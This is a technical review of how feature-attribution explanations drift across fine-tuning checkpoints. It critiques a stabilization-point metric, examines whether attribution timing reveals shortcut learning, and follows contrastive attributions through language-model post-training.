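A developer who looked only at the first three epochs of a five-epoch run would place the stabilization point at epoch 2. After all five epochs, the developer would move it to epoch 3, even though the first three checkpoints had not changed. The developer also can't use the RSP to decide when to stop training, because calculating the median requires the complete curve.

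Dhayalkar's wording doesn't quite match his formula, either. He describes a window in which every epoch's drift is below the threshold, but the formula only requires the average drift to be at or below it. For a falling five-epoch curve, $D_3$ is above the median, so the stricter rule in the wording gives 4. The reported value of 3.0 fits the formula.

A threshold chosen before training would solve most of these problems, but it has to be above the noise floor. Judging by Yang and colleagues' repeated runs, that floor for Kernel SHAP would be a drift of 0.84 with 200 samples per text and 0.37 with 8,000. Gradient×input has no sampling noise, so a researcher who uses it has to decide how much reordering matters. That depends on the length of the texts, because swapping two words with adjacent ranks produces a drift of 0.1 in a text of five words but only 0.0015 in a text of 20.

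The rule should also require the drift to stay below the threshold until the end of the run, because a two-epoch window can't detect a later jump. For instance, Dhayalkar's formula gives an RSP of 2 for drifts of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6.

### Smaller steps produce less drift

Without the RSP, the observation that drift falls early in fine-tuning still stands. The natural interpretation is that the classifier has found the words it will rely on. However, drift also depends on how far the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, moves them during an epoch. If the parameters go from $\theta_{t-1}$ to $\theta_t$, the attribution of a text changes, to first order, by

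$$a^{(t)} - a^{(t-1)} \approx \frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}\,\big(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}\big)$$

The derivative measures how sensitive the attribution is to the parameters. The change in attribution can shrink because this sensitivity has decreased or because the parameters moved less. If a developer set the learning rate (the factor that scales each step) to zero after epoch 3, the change would be exactly zero from then on, whatever the explanations looked like at that point.

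Many fine-tuning programs lower the learning rate linearly to zero over the run. With five epochs, the epochs receive 36%, 28%, 20%, 12% and 4% of the summed learning rate. The last four percentages are in the ratio 7:5:3:1. The following made-up example shows how this schedule could affect a drift curve. It assumes that the parameters move in the same ratio and that the attributions are equally sensitive to them throughout. It uses Pearson correlation rather than rank correlation because ranks change in jumps.

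| Epoch | Distance moved by parameters | Drift | Drift ÷ distance | √(2 × drift) ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.094 | 0.019 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.087 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.087 |

Drift falls by a factor of nearly 50, and the RSP is 3, although the model's explanations are no more settled at the end than at the beginning. The drop is so large because a correlation is the cosine of an angle $\varphi$, and $1 - \cos\varphi$ is approximately $\varphi^2/2$ when $\varphi$ is small. Halving the change in attributions therefore divides the drift by about four.

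To account for the size of the parameter change, it is better to divide the square root of the drift by the parameter distance than to divide the drift itself, which gives a result that still falls almost sevenfold (fourth column). For a single text with drift $d$, $\sqrt{2d}$ is the ordinary distance between the two lists after both are rescaled to an average of 0 and a length of 1, and in the example its ratio to the parameter distance is almost constant. If this ratio were also constant in a real run, smaller steps alone could account for the falling drift, whereas a falling ratio would be evidence that the explanations had become less sensitive to training. With Spearman correlation the relation is less regular, especially for short texts.

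*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) provides some evidence on how much step size matters. It ranks the tokens of ten test sentences by the attention they receive in a transformer, then counts how often the order of two neighbouring tokens differs between versions of the model. Fine-tuning on SST-2 with five seeds changed the parameters by about 0.001 and made 14.5% of the pairs unstable. Adding random noise of about 0.02 to all parameters made 88% unstable. The comparison is rough because random noise moves the parameters in directions that training would avoid, and because the noisy group had ten versions instead of five, which gives each pair more chances to switch. The study also measures differences between models at the end of training, rather than between epochs of one run. Still, the proportion of unstable pairs was the same after three epochs as after one, so longer training did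 not by itself make the token order less consistent between seeds.

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, directly separated the effect of step size from other causes for a different pattern. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's internal representations more in later layers than in earlier ones, as it did in 189 of Billa's 190 ordinary runs. Later layers also tend to receive larger updates, which could fully explain the pattern. To test this, Billa rescaled every update so that each layer changed by 0.1% of the size of its weights. In BERT-base, trained to fill in missing words, the slope fell only from 0.27 to 0.24, so step size explained very little of the pattern. It explained the entire pattern in Pythia-160m, trained to predict the next word, where the slope fell from 0.13 to zero.

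Researchers could apply the same control to drift curves, because it keeps the step size constant throughout training. Billa measured representations instead of attributions and trained for only one epoch under this condition, so the results don't show which of the two cases Dhayalkar's classifiers resemble. Even with equal steps, the distance between two checkpoints can vary, because steps in opposite directions cancel out. Researchers would still need to measure that distance, which requires only the saved parameters.

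Changes in attributions can be compared with changes in the model's behaviour as well as with parameter distance, because some changes to the parameters hardly affect what a model does and others affect it a great deal. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposed comparing the change in an explanation with the change in the model's behaviour, including its internal representations, after small edits to the input of a fixed model. *Delta-Audit* (2025) examined changes to the model itself, such as fine-tuning, and related shifts in attributions to shifts in behaviour. A drift curve could show the change in predicted probabilities on the probe set next to the change in attributions, which would reveal any epoch in which the attributions moved and the probabilities did not.

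### Small changes can add up

Low drift means that two successive checkpoints have similar explanations. It does not limit the change over the whole run very much, because many small changes in the same direction can produce a large one. Suppose the word "good" starts as the most important of five words and falls by one place in each epoch:

| Epoch | Words in order of importance | Drift since previous epoch | Distance to epoch 5 |
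|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good, surprisingly, film, is, the | – | 1.0 |
| 2 | surprisingly, good, film, is, the | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | surprisingly, film, good, is, the | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | surprisingly, film, is, good, the | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | surprisingly, film, is, the, good | 0.1 | 0 |

Every drift is 0.1, the smallest possible value above zero for a text of this length. Yet the first and last rankings have a correlation of zero, and the most important word has become the least important. Dhayalkar's rule gives an RSP of 2 for this run, because a constant curve equals its own median.

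For longer texts, the angles between successive attributions limit how far the attributions can move over several epochs. If the drift of a text is 0.05 in each of four successive epochs, each epoch's attributions have a correlation of 0.95 with the previous ones, which corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. Four such angles add up to at most 73 degrees, whose cosine is 0.30, so the correlation between the first and last attributions must be at least 0.30. If the four changes were unrelated to one another, the correlation would be about $0.95^4$, or 0.81. The attributions could also return to where they started. The drift curve is the same in all three cases.

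The last column of the table offers a way to distinguish them. It gives the distance of each checkpoint from the final one, using the same measure as before:

$$F_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1 - \rho\big(a_i^{(t)},\, a_i^{(T)}\big)\Big)$$

In the example, $F_t$ declines gradually until the end of the run, which shows that the explanations kept changing throughout. If they had settled after epoch 2, $F_t$ would have been close to zero from then on. However, $F_t$ is zero at the last epoch by definition, so the final part of the decline means little, and a longer run can change every value. It is therefore worth comparing all pairs of checkpoints (ten pairs for five checkpoints), which requires no additional attributions.

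The final checkpoint is a convenient reference, but similarity to its attributions doesn't show that an earlier checkpoint's attributions are good. The same problem arises in continual learning, where a model learns a series of tasks one after another. In *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) use "explanation drift" in a narrower sense, to mean that an image classifier stays accurate while its attention moves from relevant features, such as a bird's beak, to irrelevant ones, such as the foliage behind it. Earlier methods tried to prevent this by storing the model's heatmap for an image and penalizing later departures from it. Elisha et al. object that if the model was already attending to the foliage when the heatmap was stored, the penalty preserves the mistake. They instead use a language model to list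 typical features of each class and a segmentation model to find them in the image, so the reference does not depend on the classifier.

### Changes that the drift curve leaves out

The drift curve begins with the comparison between epochs 1 and 2, so it leaves out changes during the first epoch. An older experiment suggests that these can be a large part of the total change. Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Translationese*, trained BERT classifiers to distinguish original German texts from German translations of Spanish. They compared integrated gradients from successive checkpoints by eye, for one original and one translated paragraph.

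One of their models started from random parameters, and some of its attributions changed sign during training. Another learned to predict 108 handcrafted statistics of each text before being fully fine-tuned, and its attributions seemed settled by the early checkpoints. Both reached an accuracy of 89.3%. A third version kept the parameters from that first stage fixed and trained only a new classification head. Its attributions looked very different from those of the model trained from scratch, while the fully fine-tuned model's attributions were similar to them. The fully fine-tuned model therefore probably changed its attributions a great deal before the early checkpoints, which an epoch-by-epoch comparison would miss. These comparisons used only two paragraphs of text, and Dhayalkar's experiment improves on that by measuring drift on 500 texts. But measuring the pretrained model and several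 checkpoints within the first epoch as well would show much more.

When a network starts from random parameters, larger changes can also come after the first epoch. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) describes a small network that sorts curves from number theory into two classes, using one number for each prime. After epoch 1, a map of the gradients averaged over many curves looked like noise. By epoch 4, the map was smooth and had opposite signs for the two classes. Over training, it concentrated on the smaller primes, where the classes differ most. The early stabilization of DistilBERT and MiniLM may be partly due to pretraining, and may not occur in models trained from scratch.

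Rank correlation also leaves out the size of the scores and how concentrated they are. Terzieva, Muschalik and colleagues, in *Identifying Trends in Feature Attributions during Training of Neural Networks*, tracked these two properties in a study they presented at a workshop in September 2023. Their networks classified images: items of clothing in FashionMNIST, and animals and vehicles in CIFAR10. They measured concentration by Shannon entropy,

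$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of feature $j$ in the total attribution. Entropy is highest when all features have equal shares and zero when one feature has everything. For the made-up shares of "the film is surprisingly good", it falls from 2.04 bits at epoch 2 to 1.69 bits at epoch 4, with a maximum of 2.32 for five words.

Terzieva and colleagues found that attributions grew in magnitude and fell in entropy during training, regardless of how well the network generalized to new images. They computed the attributions with LRP and with Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the gradients at a convolutional layer, but the Grad-CAM values were too volatile to give significant results. Some of the growth in magnitude is expected, because LRP distributes the output score over the input, and a network usually gives higher scores to the correct class as it becomes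 more confident.

Neither trend shows that explanations stabilize, because magnitude and entropy stay the same if two pixels exchange their scores. A heatmap could become steadily more concentrated while moving from one part of the image to another. Magnitude and entropy can complement a drift curve, but the evidence for both trends comes from image classifiers, and the trends may not hold for fine-tuned language models.

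A single number per epoch can't show which words gained or lost importance, either. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), a position paper, recommends explaining the change itself. One of its examples subtracts each token's attribution before fine-tuning from its attribution afterwards. "Headache" had the highest score in the fine-tuned model, but "mild" had gained the most for all three fine-tuning seeds. Someone who looked only at the final scores would have wrongly picked "headache" as the word whose importance fine-tuning raised most.

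*Why Does It Look There?* (2026) applies a similar subtraction to successive checkpoints of image classifiers. It first groups image parts that show the same visual pattern and averages the attribution in each group, which makes the changes easier to compare across images. A researcher could group tokens in the same way, for example into negations, names and punctuation. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) suggests monitoring attributions in large language models to check whether further training has corrected a failure by changing which tokens the model relies on.

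These methods all assume that attributions change when the model does. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) tested this by modifying images, for example with a watermark, so that a network could become more accurate only by relying more on the modification. As accuracy rose during training, the share of attribution on the modified feature should have risen too. It rose consistently for SHAP with the watermark, but the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations of explainer and feature. With such an explainer, drift could be low even while the model was learning to use a new feature.

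Gradient-based explainers of text classifiers especially need this check, given how one performed in Zafar and colleagues' test with random classification heads. That explainer was not gradient×input, so the result does not apply directly to Dhayalkar's curves. A researcher could run the same test on the probe set by replacing the head with a random one and measuring the resulting drift. If that drift were no larger than the drift between late epochs, the low values at the end of the curve would not be evidence that the model had stopped changing.

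## Can changing attributions reveal that a classifier is learning a shortcut?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the task as intended. Attributions can show that a classifier relies on a shortcut if the researcher already knows which words to check. It is much less certain that the timing of changes in attributions can reveal an unknown shortcut, and researchers have interpreted that timing in opposite ways. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) treat an explanation that has hardly changed since the first epoch as a sign of a shortcut, whereas Dhayalkar considers stable explanations a reason to select a checkpoint.

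### The idea that shortcuts come first

Du and colleagues studied two tasks in which a classifier compares two texts. In MNLI, it decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In FEVER, it decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses and claims, and often used words such as "not" and "never" to express a contradiction. A classifier can therefore often guess the label without comparing the texts. On FEVER, a BERT model that saw only the claims reached 67.2% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for one that also saw the evidence.

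Du and colleagues argue that training picks up such words first because they reduce the loss fastest. If so, a text that the model classifies by a shortcut should have a similar explanation after the first epoch and at the end of training. Let $f_1$ be the model after epoch 1, $f$ the final model, and $g$ the list of integrated-gradients scores for text $x_i$. The measure is

$$v_i = \begin{cases} \cos\big(g(f_1(x_i)),\, g(f(x_i))\big) & \text{if both models predict the same class} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

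A second measure checks whether the important words are statistically suspicious. For each word $w$ and label $y$, Du and colleagues compute the local mutual information,

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

which is high for words that are both common and associated with the label. Suppose a word makes up 1% of the training text and 60% of its occurrences are in contradictions, which are a third of the data. Its score is 0.0035. A word a thousand times rarer scores about 400 times less, even if 90% of its occurrences are in contradictions. The top 5% of words are therefore mostly function words, negations, numbers and punctuation. The measure $u_i$ is 1 if either of the two words with the highest attributions is in this group, and 0 otherwise.

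Du and colleagues add $u_i$ and $v_i$ and rescale the sum to a "shortcut degree" $b_i$ between 0 and 1. They then train a new model of the same design, partly on the true labels and partly on the first model's predicted probabilities $\sigma_{i,j}$, which they soften according to $b_i$:

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{\sigma_{i,j}^{\,1-b_i}}{\sum_k \sigma_{i,k}^{\,1-b_i}}$$

For example, predicted probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 stay the same if $b_i$ is 0, become about 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08 if it is 0.5, and become one third each if it is 1. Training therefore pushes the new model less strongly towards confident predictions on texts with a high shortcut degree. The softened targets receive 80% of the weight in the loss.

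They tested the models on challenge sets in which the shortcuts fail. HANS consists of sentence pairs with nearly the same words, many of which are not entailments, such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists". In the two symmetric versions of FEVER, each suspicious word appears with both "support" and "refute" labels. The accuracies for BERT, in percent and averaged over three seeds, were:

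| Test set | Ordinary training | Softened targets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI validation | 84.20 | 84.39 | 0.19 |
| MNLI hard set | 75.38 | 77.12 | 1.74 |
| HANS | 52.17 | 58.03 | 5.86 |
| FEVER validation | 85.10 | 85.46 | 0.36 |
| FEVER symmetric 1 | 54.01 | 57.88 | 3.87 |
| FEVER symmetric 2 | 62.40 | 65.03 | 2.63 |

DistilBERT gained between 0.7 and 2.1 points on the same challenge sets.

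### How much of the gain comes from the timing?

These gains are only weak evidence that early explanations identify shortcuts. When Du and colleagues randomly assigned the shortcut degrees to the wrong texts, accuracy on HANS still rose to 55.28%, an increase more than half as large as the full gain. Softening confident predictions therefore seems to help on HANS even when it targets arbitrary texts. The MNLI hard set supports the measure better, because random assignment lowered accuracy there to 73.66%, while using $v_i$ alone raised it to 76.51%.

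Three seeds are also too few to reliably detect a difference of a few points on HANS. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) report a standard deviation of 3.4 points between seeds for BERT. If Du and colleagues' models varied as much, the standard error of a difference between two three-seed averages would be about 2.8 points.

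Du and colleagues also tested the order of learning directly. They split the MNLI training data into halves with high and low $b_i$ and trained on one half after the other. With the high half first, validation accuracy rose quickly and then fell when training moved to the other half. However, this test is partly circular. A high $v_i$ requires the original model's prediction after epoch 1 to match its final one, so the high half tends to contain texts whose final prediction the model reached early. These texts may be easy for reasons other than shortcuts.

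The way they computed $v_i$ makes it even harder to interpret. During the first epoch, they froze the encoder, the pretrained part of the model, and trained only the classification head. The early snapshot therefore shows what a new head can extract from unchanged BERT representations, which may differ from what ordinary fine-tuning learns first. They also computed attributions only through the head. The vector the head receives for each word already contains information from the rest of the text, so a high score for "not" doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself mattered. Finally, they reduced each word's attribution vector to its length, which can't be negative. Even unrelated lists of non-negative scores can have a high cosine similarity, so much of the variation in $v_i$ may come from whether the predicted class changed.

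Methods that don't use attributions have since produced larger gains. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) uses the mistakes of a small auxiliary model to find likely exceptions to a shortcut, then mixes these examples' internal representations into those of other examples with the same label. This raised BERT's accuracy on out-of-distribution data, where the training set's correlations fail, from 62.4% to 75.6% for MNLI and from 55.9% to 68.7% for FEVER. Shortcuts may still be learned first, but these results show that reducing reliance on them does not require tracking explanations.

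### A shortcut planted on purpose

A planted shortcut avoids the question of which words are suspicious. In his second experiment, Dhayalkar trained the same models on the same tasks with his artificial label marker in about 80% of the training texts and none of the validation texts. He then measured the marker's average share of the total absolute attribution on 200 training examples that contained it:

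$$M_t = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{marker}} \frac{|a_{i,j}^{(t)}|}{\sum_k |a_{i,k}^{(t)}|}$$

Here $a_{i,j}^{(t)}$ is the score of token $j$ in text $i$ after epoch $t$. If all tokens in a 20-token text had equal shares, a one-token marker would get 0.05, so a value well above that would indicate that the classifier relies on the marker.

Dhayalkar reports that $M_t$ peaked near the Reasoning Stabilization Point (RSP), which was epoch 3, while validation accuracy remained high. The curves come from one representative seed, and he writes in their caption that $M_t$ increases or peaks near that point, so the peak may not occur in every setting or run. He concludes that attributions can reveal reliance on a shortcut when accuracy does not.

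The RSP did not reveal the shortcut. It was 3.0 in all four settings with the marker and in all four without it, because the formula gives 3.0 for any steadily falling five-epoch drift curve. Drift was also a poor detector here because Dhayalkar computed it on validation texts, none of which contained the marker. It could therefore capture the shortcut's side effects on other words, but not the marker's own attribution.

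Accuracy did not hide the shortcut completely, either. The highest validation accuracy, averaged over three seeds, fell in every setting:

| Model and task | Without marker (%) | With marker (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 91.21 | 89.87 | −1.34 |
| DistilBERT, QNLI | 88.91 | 84.56 | −4.35 |
| MiniLM, SST-2 | 92.09 | 90.63 | −1.46 |
| MiniLM, QNLI | 91.39 | 88.82 | −2.57 |

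A developer would notice these losses only by comparing the model with one trained on clean data, which may not exist. Validation data usually come from the same source as the training data, and if the validation texts had also contained the marker, accuracy would probably have risen.

The accuracies also show that the models learned much of the intended task. A classifier that used only the marker and guessed when it was missing would score about 90% on balanced training data but 50% on the clean validation set. Dhayalkar did not test the models on texts with the wrong marker, so his results don't show how often the marker would have overridden the rest of the text.

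An experiment by Du and colleagues gives clearer evidence that a model can learn a shortcut with little loss of accuracy on ordinary texts. They added a rare quotation mark to 10% of the entailment examples in MNLI, about 3% of the training data if the three classes are equally common. DistilBERT trained on this data had an accuracy of 81.96% on ordinary validation texts, compared with 82.37% when trained without the added marks. But when they added the mark to every text in the hard set, the model labelled all of them as entailments. The mark also received the highest attribution in their examples.

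In both experiments, the researchers knew which token to examine. Anyone who knows this can run a more direct test by replacing the marker with the opposite one and counting how many predictions change. $M_t$ is useful for following a suspected shortcut through training, but the replacement test measures the effect on predictions without relying on an explainer.

*UNMASK* (2026) addresses the harder problem of screening many candidate features. For each feature associated with a label, it takes the training examples that contain the feature but have a different label. It then tests whether the classifier predicts the associated label more often for these examples than for examples without the feature. The test requires the data to contain such exceptions. Dhayalkar's training set had none because his marker always matched the label, so a researcher would have to create them. A researcher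 could also compute $M_t$ for every frequent token and look for unexpected increases, although a large increase could mean that the model is learning a legitimate word.

### Is early stability a good or a bad sign?

The two papers differ on when shortcuts appear. Du and colleagues expect them in the first epoch. Dhayalkar suggests that continued drift after the RSP, with little gain in accuracy, may be a sign that the model is shifting towards fragile cues. He also suggests that stopping near the RSP could preserve or improve robustness, but he does not test this on a challenge set, and the text still contains a note proposing to remove the claim.

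Du and colleagues soften a text's training target if its explanation is nearly the same after epoch 1 as at the end, whereas Dhayalkar treats that similarity as evidence that the model has reached a reliable state. Dhayalkar recommends selecting the checkpoint at the RSP, but if $M_t$ peaks near the RSP in his marker experiment, that checkpoint has nearly the highest share of attribution on the shortcut.

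Part of the conflict may come from the choice of tasks. In SST-2's film reviews, "terrible" is easy to learn and a good reason to predict a negative label. In MNLI, "never" is just as easy to learn, but it doesn't by itself show that two sentences contradict each other. Attributions that stabilize early could therefore be harmless in SST-2 but a sign of a shortcut in MNLI.

Evidence from fine-tuned language models suggests caution in judging a model by its early checkpoints. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for 20 epochs. Validation accuracy levelled off around epoch 3, but accuracy on HANS and on a similar challenge set for paraphrases kept rising until about epoch 10. Their BERT models reached 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work with shorter fine-tuning. The improvement depended on rare counterexamples in the training data, and the loss on these took more than 15 epochs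 to approach zero.

Fine-tuned BERT still averaged only 52% accuracy on HANS over ten seeds in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), and it labelled 94.7% of the pairs as entailments. GPT-4o reached 82% without fine-tuning, so the size of the problem in small classifiers is a poor guide to its size in larger models.

Tu and colleagues did not measure attributions. An ordinary drift curve might miss the late improvement because exceptions to the shortcut are rare. They counted 727 non-entailment examples among MNLI's 393,000 training examples in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. At that rate, a random probe set of 500 texts would contain about one. Even if its word ranking changed enough to give it a drift of 1, the average drift would rise by only 0.002.

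Recent theory mostly supports the view that networks learn simple shortcuts first. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a two-layer network trained on data where the correct label depends on whether two inputs differ. A third input usually matches the label and is easier to use. They prove that the network learns this shortcut first, and that the shortcut then suppresses learning of the correct rule. If exceptions, where the third input doesn't match the label, are rare enough, accuracy on them approaches zero, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the rule without the shortcut. With a constant share of exceptions, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the rule but does not forget the shortcut.

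Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for the order of learning in a simplified model. If the shortcut matches the label in a share $\alpha$ of examples, it is learned faster initially when

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature. With a 90% match, the shortcut has to be more than 1.25 times as strong. In bird photographs, the output based on the background also settled much sooner than the output based on the bird.

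However, the order and the outcome depend on the training conditions. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured handwritten digits. The networks learned the colour shortcut early, and digit shape became dominant later. Noise in the images increased the reliance on colour, and smaller batches reduced it.

Misleading features can also be complex. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicted that networks would use simple shortcuts when data are scarce and complex misleading cues, such as a large set of watermarks, only when data are plentiful. Experiments with digit images supported this. They varied the amount of data and not the number of epochs, but the results make it unsafe to assume that features a model learns late in training are sound.

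A stable model may have learned either the shortcut or the intended feature. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves "does" to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". The training questions fitted both rules. All models had perfect accuracy on sentences similar to the training data. On sentences that distinguished the rules, the runs with stable accuracy ended at either 100% or 0%, so stability showed that a model was following one rule but not whether it was the correct one. These experiments tracked accuracy, and attributions might behave differently.

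Comparing the two views directly would require measuring out-of-distribution accuracy at every checkpoint of a run of at least ten epochs. Researchers could take the checkpoint selected by a fixed drift threshold, the one selected by validation accuracy and the final one, then compare them on HANS or on texts with reversed markers. If the checkpoint selected by drift did at least as well as the others across many seeds, that would support Dhayalkar's advice. To test Du and colleagues' measure, researchers could check whether texts with a high $v_i$ are the ones whose predictions change when the marker is reversed.

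The second test also needs a control for easy but legitimate features. Suppose the training data contain two equally common markers that predict the label equally well, but only one remains valid after deployment. The model should learn both at about the same time, so their attributions should stabilize together. Identifying the shortcut requires data in which one marker no longer predicts the label.

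## How do attributions change while a large language model is post-trained?

A sentiment classifier chooses between two classes, but a generative language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Researchers therefore have to decide which output to explain before they can compare the language model's attributions across checkpoints. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (April 2026), Tan and colleagues chose to explain a model's preference for a wrong token over a correct one. They followed this preference through post-training, the stages of training that teach a text-continuing model to follow instructions. As the model corrected its mistakes, the attributions shifted towards the correct tokens. Some of this shift results from how the researchers selected the cases and how the scores are calculated.

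### Why this token instead of that one?

Yin and Neubig (2022) show in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* that explaining the logit of the chosen token, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities, is often uninformative. For example, GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient×input usually gives the highest attribution to the last word before the prediction, in this case "from". That word helps explain why the next one ends in "-ing", but not why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking".

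Yin and Neubig therefore explain why the model preferred a target token to a specific alternative, the foil. For gradient×input, the contrastive score of input token $t$ is

$$a_t = \nabla_{x_t}\big(\ell_{\text{target}} - \ell_{\text{foil}}\big)\cdot x_t$$

where $\ell$ is a logit. This equals the token's attribution for the target minus its attribution for the foil, so a word that supports both equally gets zero. With "crying" as the foil, the explanation highlighted "dog", and with "walking" it highlighted "stop". Yin and Neubig also tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo on sentences in which a grammatical rule determines the relevant earlier word. Contrastive scores picked out that word better overall than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores.

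Tan and colleagues apply the idea to failures. The target is the first wrong token in the model's answer, and the foil is a token that would have led to a better answer:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \ell_{\text{correct}}$$

They trace this logit difference back to the input with AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. A token with positive relevance supports the wrong choice, and one with negative relevance supports the correct choice. In one case, the prompt asked for a Shakespearean travel itinerary for Japan without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where the correct choice was " and". The word "commas" in the prompt should have had negative relevance. It did in the larger Qwen3-4B, but not in Qwen3-0.6B.

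### Following failures through post-training

Tan and colleagues ran the checkpoint experiment on Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model with seven billion parameters whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. Its post-training has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it receives rewards for answers that pass an automatic check.

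They looked for failures at step 1,000 of SFT on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions such as the ban on commas. They then explained the same pairs of tokens at eight SFT checkpoints, one after DPO and three during RLVR. Their description of the experiment doesn't give the number of cases, and Microsoft's *Debug-XAI* repository, which has their code, contains none of the prompts or answers needed to count them. Their main IFEval analysis, with Qwen3-0.6B, had 21 cases.

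They divided each input into the instruction ("not allowed to use any commas"), the query (the task itself) and the part of the answer already written. The average logit difference fell steadily during training. Relevance dropped most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and dropped markedly again between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Both drops came mainly from the query and the answer, while the relevance of the instruction declined more gradually. DPO shifted the relevance of all three parts further towards the correct token, and RLVR changed it only modestly.

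Tan and colleagues suggest that RLVR had little effect because it concentrates on multi-step reasoning and because SFT had already corrected many of the failures. The first reason is doubtful, since *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists instruction following among the skills that the post-training data target. The experiment may also have missed some of RLVR's effect, because Olmo-3-7B-Think learns to write a reasoning trace before it answers, and Tan and colleagues switched off this thinking mode for IFEval. They found that switching it off made little difference to their classification of failures, but they checked this only for Qwen3-0.6B.

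The experiment also keeps the beginning of each answer fixed, which makes the checkpoints comparable, but a later checkpoint might never have generated "In the land of thy golden halls". It might also assign a higher logit to a third token than to either the comma or " and", so a lower logit difference alone does not show that the model would now follow the instruction.

### Failures tend to improve after selection

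Tan and colleagues conclude that training progressively corrects failures through systematic shifts in attribution. However, the experiment included only cases in which the model preferred the wrong token at step 1,000. Some of these preferences were probably slight or temporary, and they would tend to reverse at another checkpoint through regression to the mean, even if the model had not improved overall.

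A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that the logit differences at an early and a late checkpoint are both normally distributed with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2, and that their correlation is 0.7. The model then prefers the wrong token in 16% of cases at each checkpoint. The table shows the average logit difference of the cases that a researcher would select as failures, first without any improvement and then with an improvement of 1 in the overall mean:

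| | Early failures, followed forwards | Late failures, traced backwards |
|---|---|---|
| No overall improvement | 1.05 → 0.14 | 1.05 → 0.14 |
| Mean improves from −2 to −3 | 1.05 → −0.86 | 0.88 → 0.71 |

In the first row, the average falls by 0.91 even though the model is no better. At the late checkpoint, the model would prefer the correct token in 47% of the selected failures, but it would make as many new mistakes elsewhere as it corrects.

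Real models switch back and forth in this way. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, trained three Qwen2.5 models with SFT or reinforcement learning and tested eight checkpoints of each run. Depending on the model and benchmark, the model answered between 6.4% and 56.1% of the questions correctly at some checkpoint but wrongly at the last. The highest figures are for a multiple-choice benchmark, on which lucky guesses are common. The range was 6.4% to 29.8% on the mathematics benchmarks OlympiadBench and MATH-500.

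Selection could explain the timing of the largest change in Olmo, because regression to the mean is strongest right after the checkpoint at which the researcher chose the cases. It explains the drop between steps 8,000 and 10,000 less well, because selection alone would cause that drop only if the logit differences suddenly became less correlated with those at step 1,000. The later drop is therefore better evidence that training had an effect.

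Tracing failures backwards from a late checkpoint would help separate the two explanations. As the table shows, selection alone produces the same fall in both directions, while real improvement makes the fall larger going forwards than backwards. A simpler precaution is to select cases at step 1,000 but start measuring at step 2,000, after much of the regression has happened.

It would also help to follow cases that the model got right at the start. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. On multiple-choice questions, they subtract the changes they would expect from guessing. For a question with $k$ options, they estimate the share that goes from right to wrong by chance as

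$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-\bar a_{\text{post}}\big)$$

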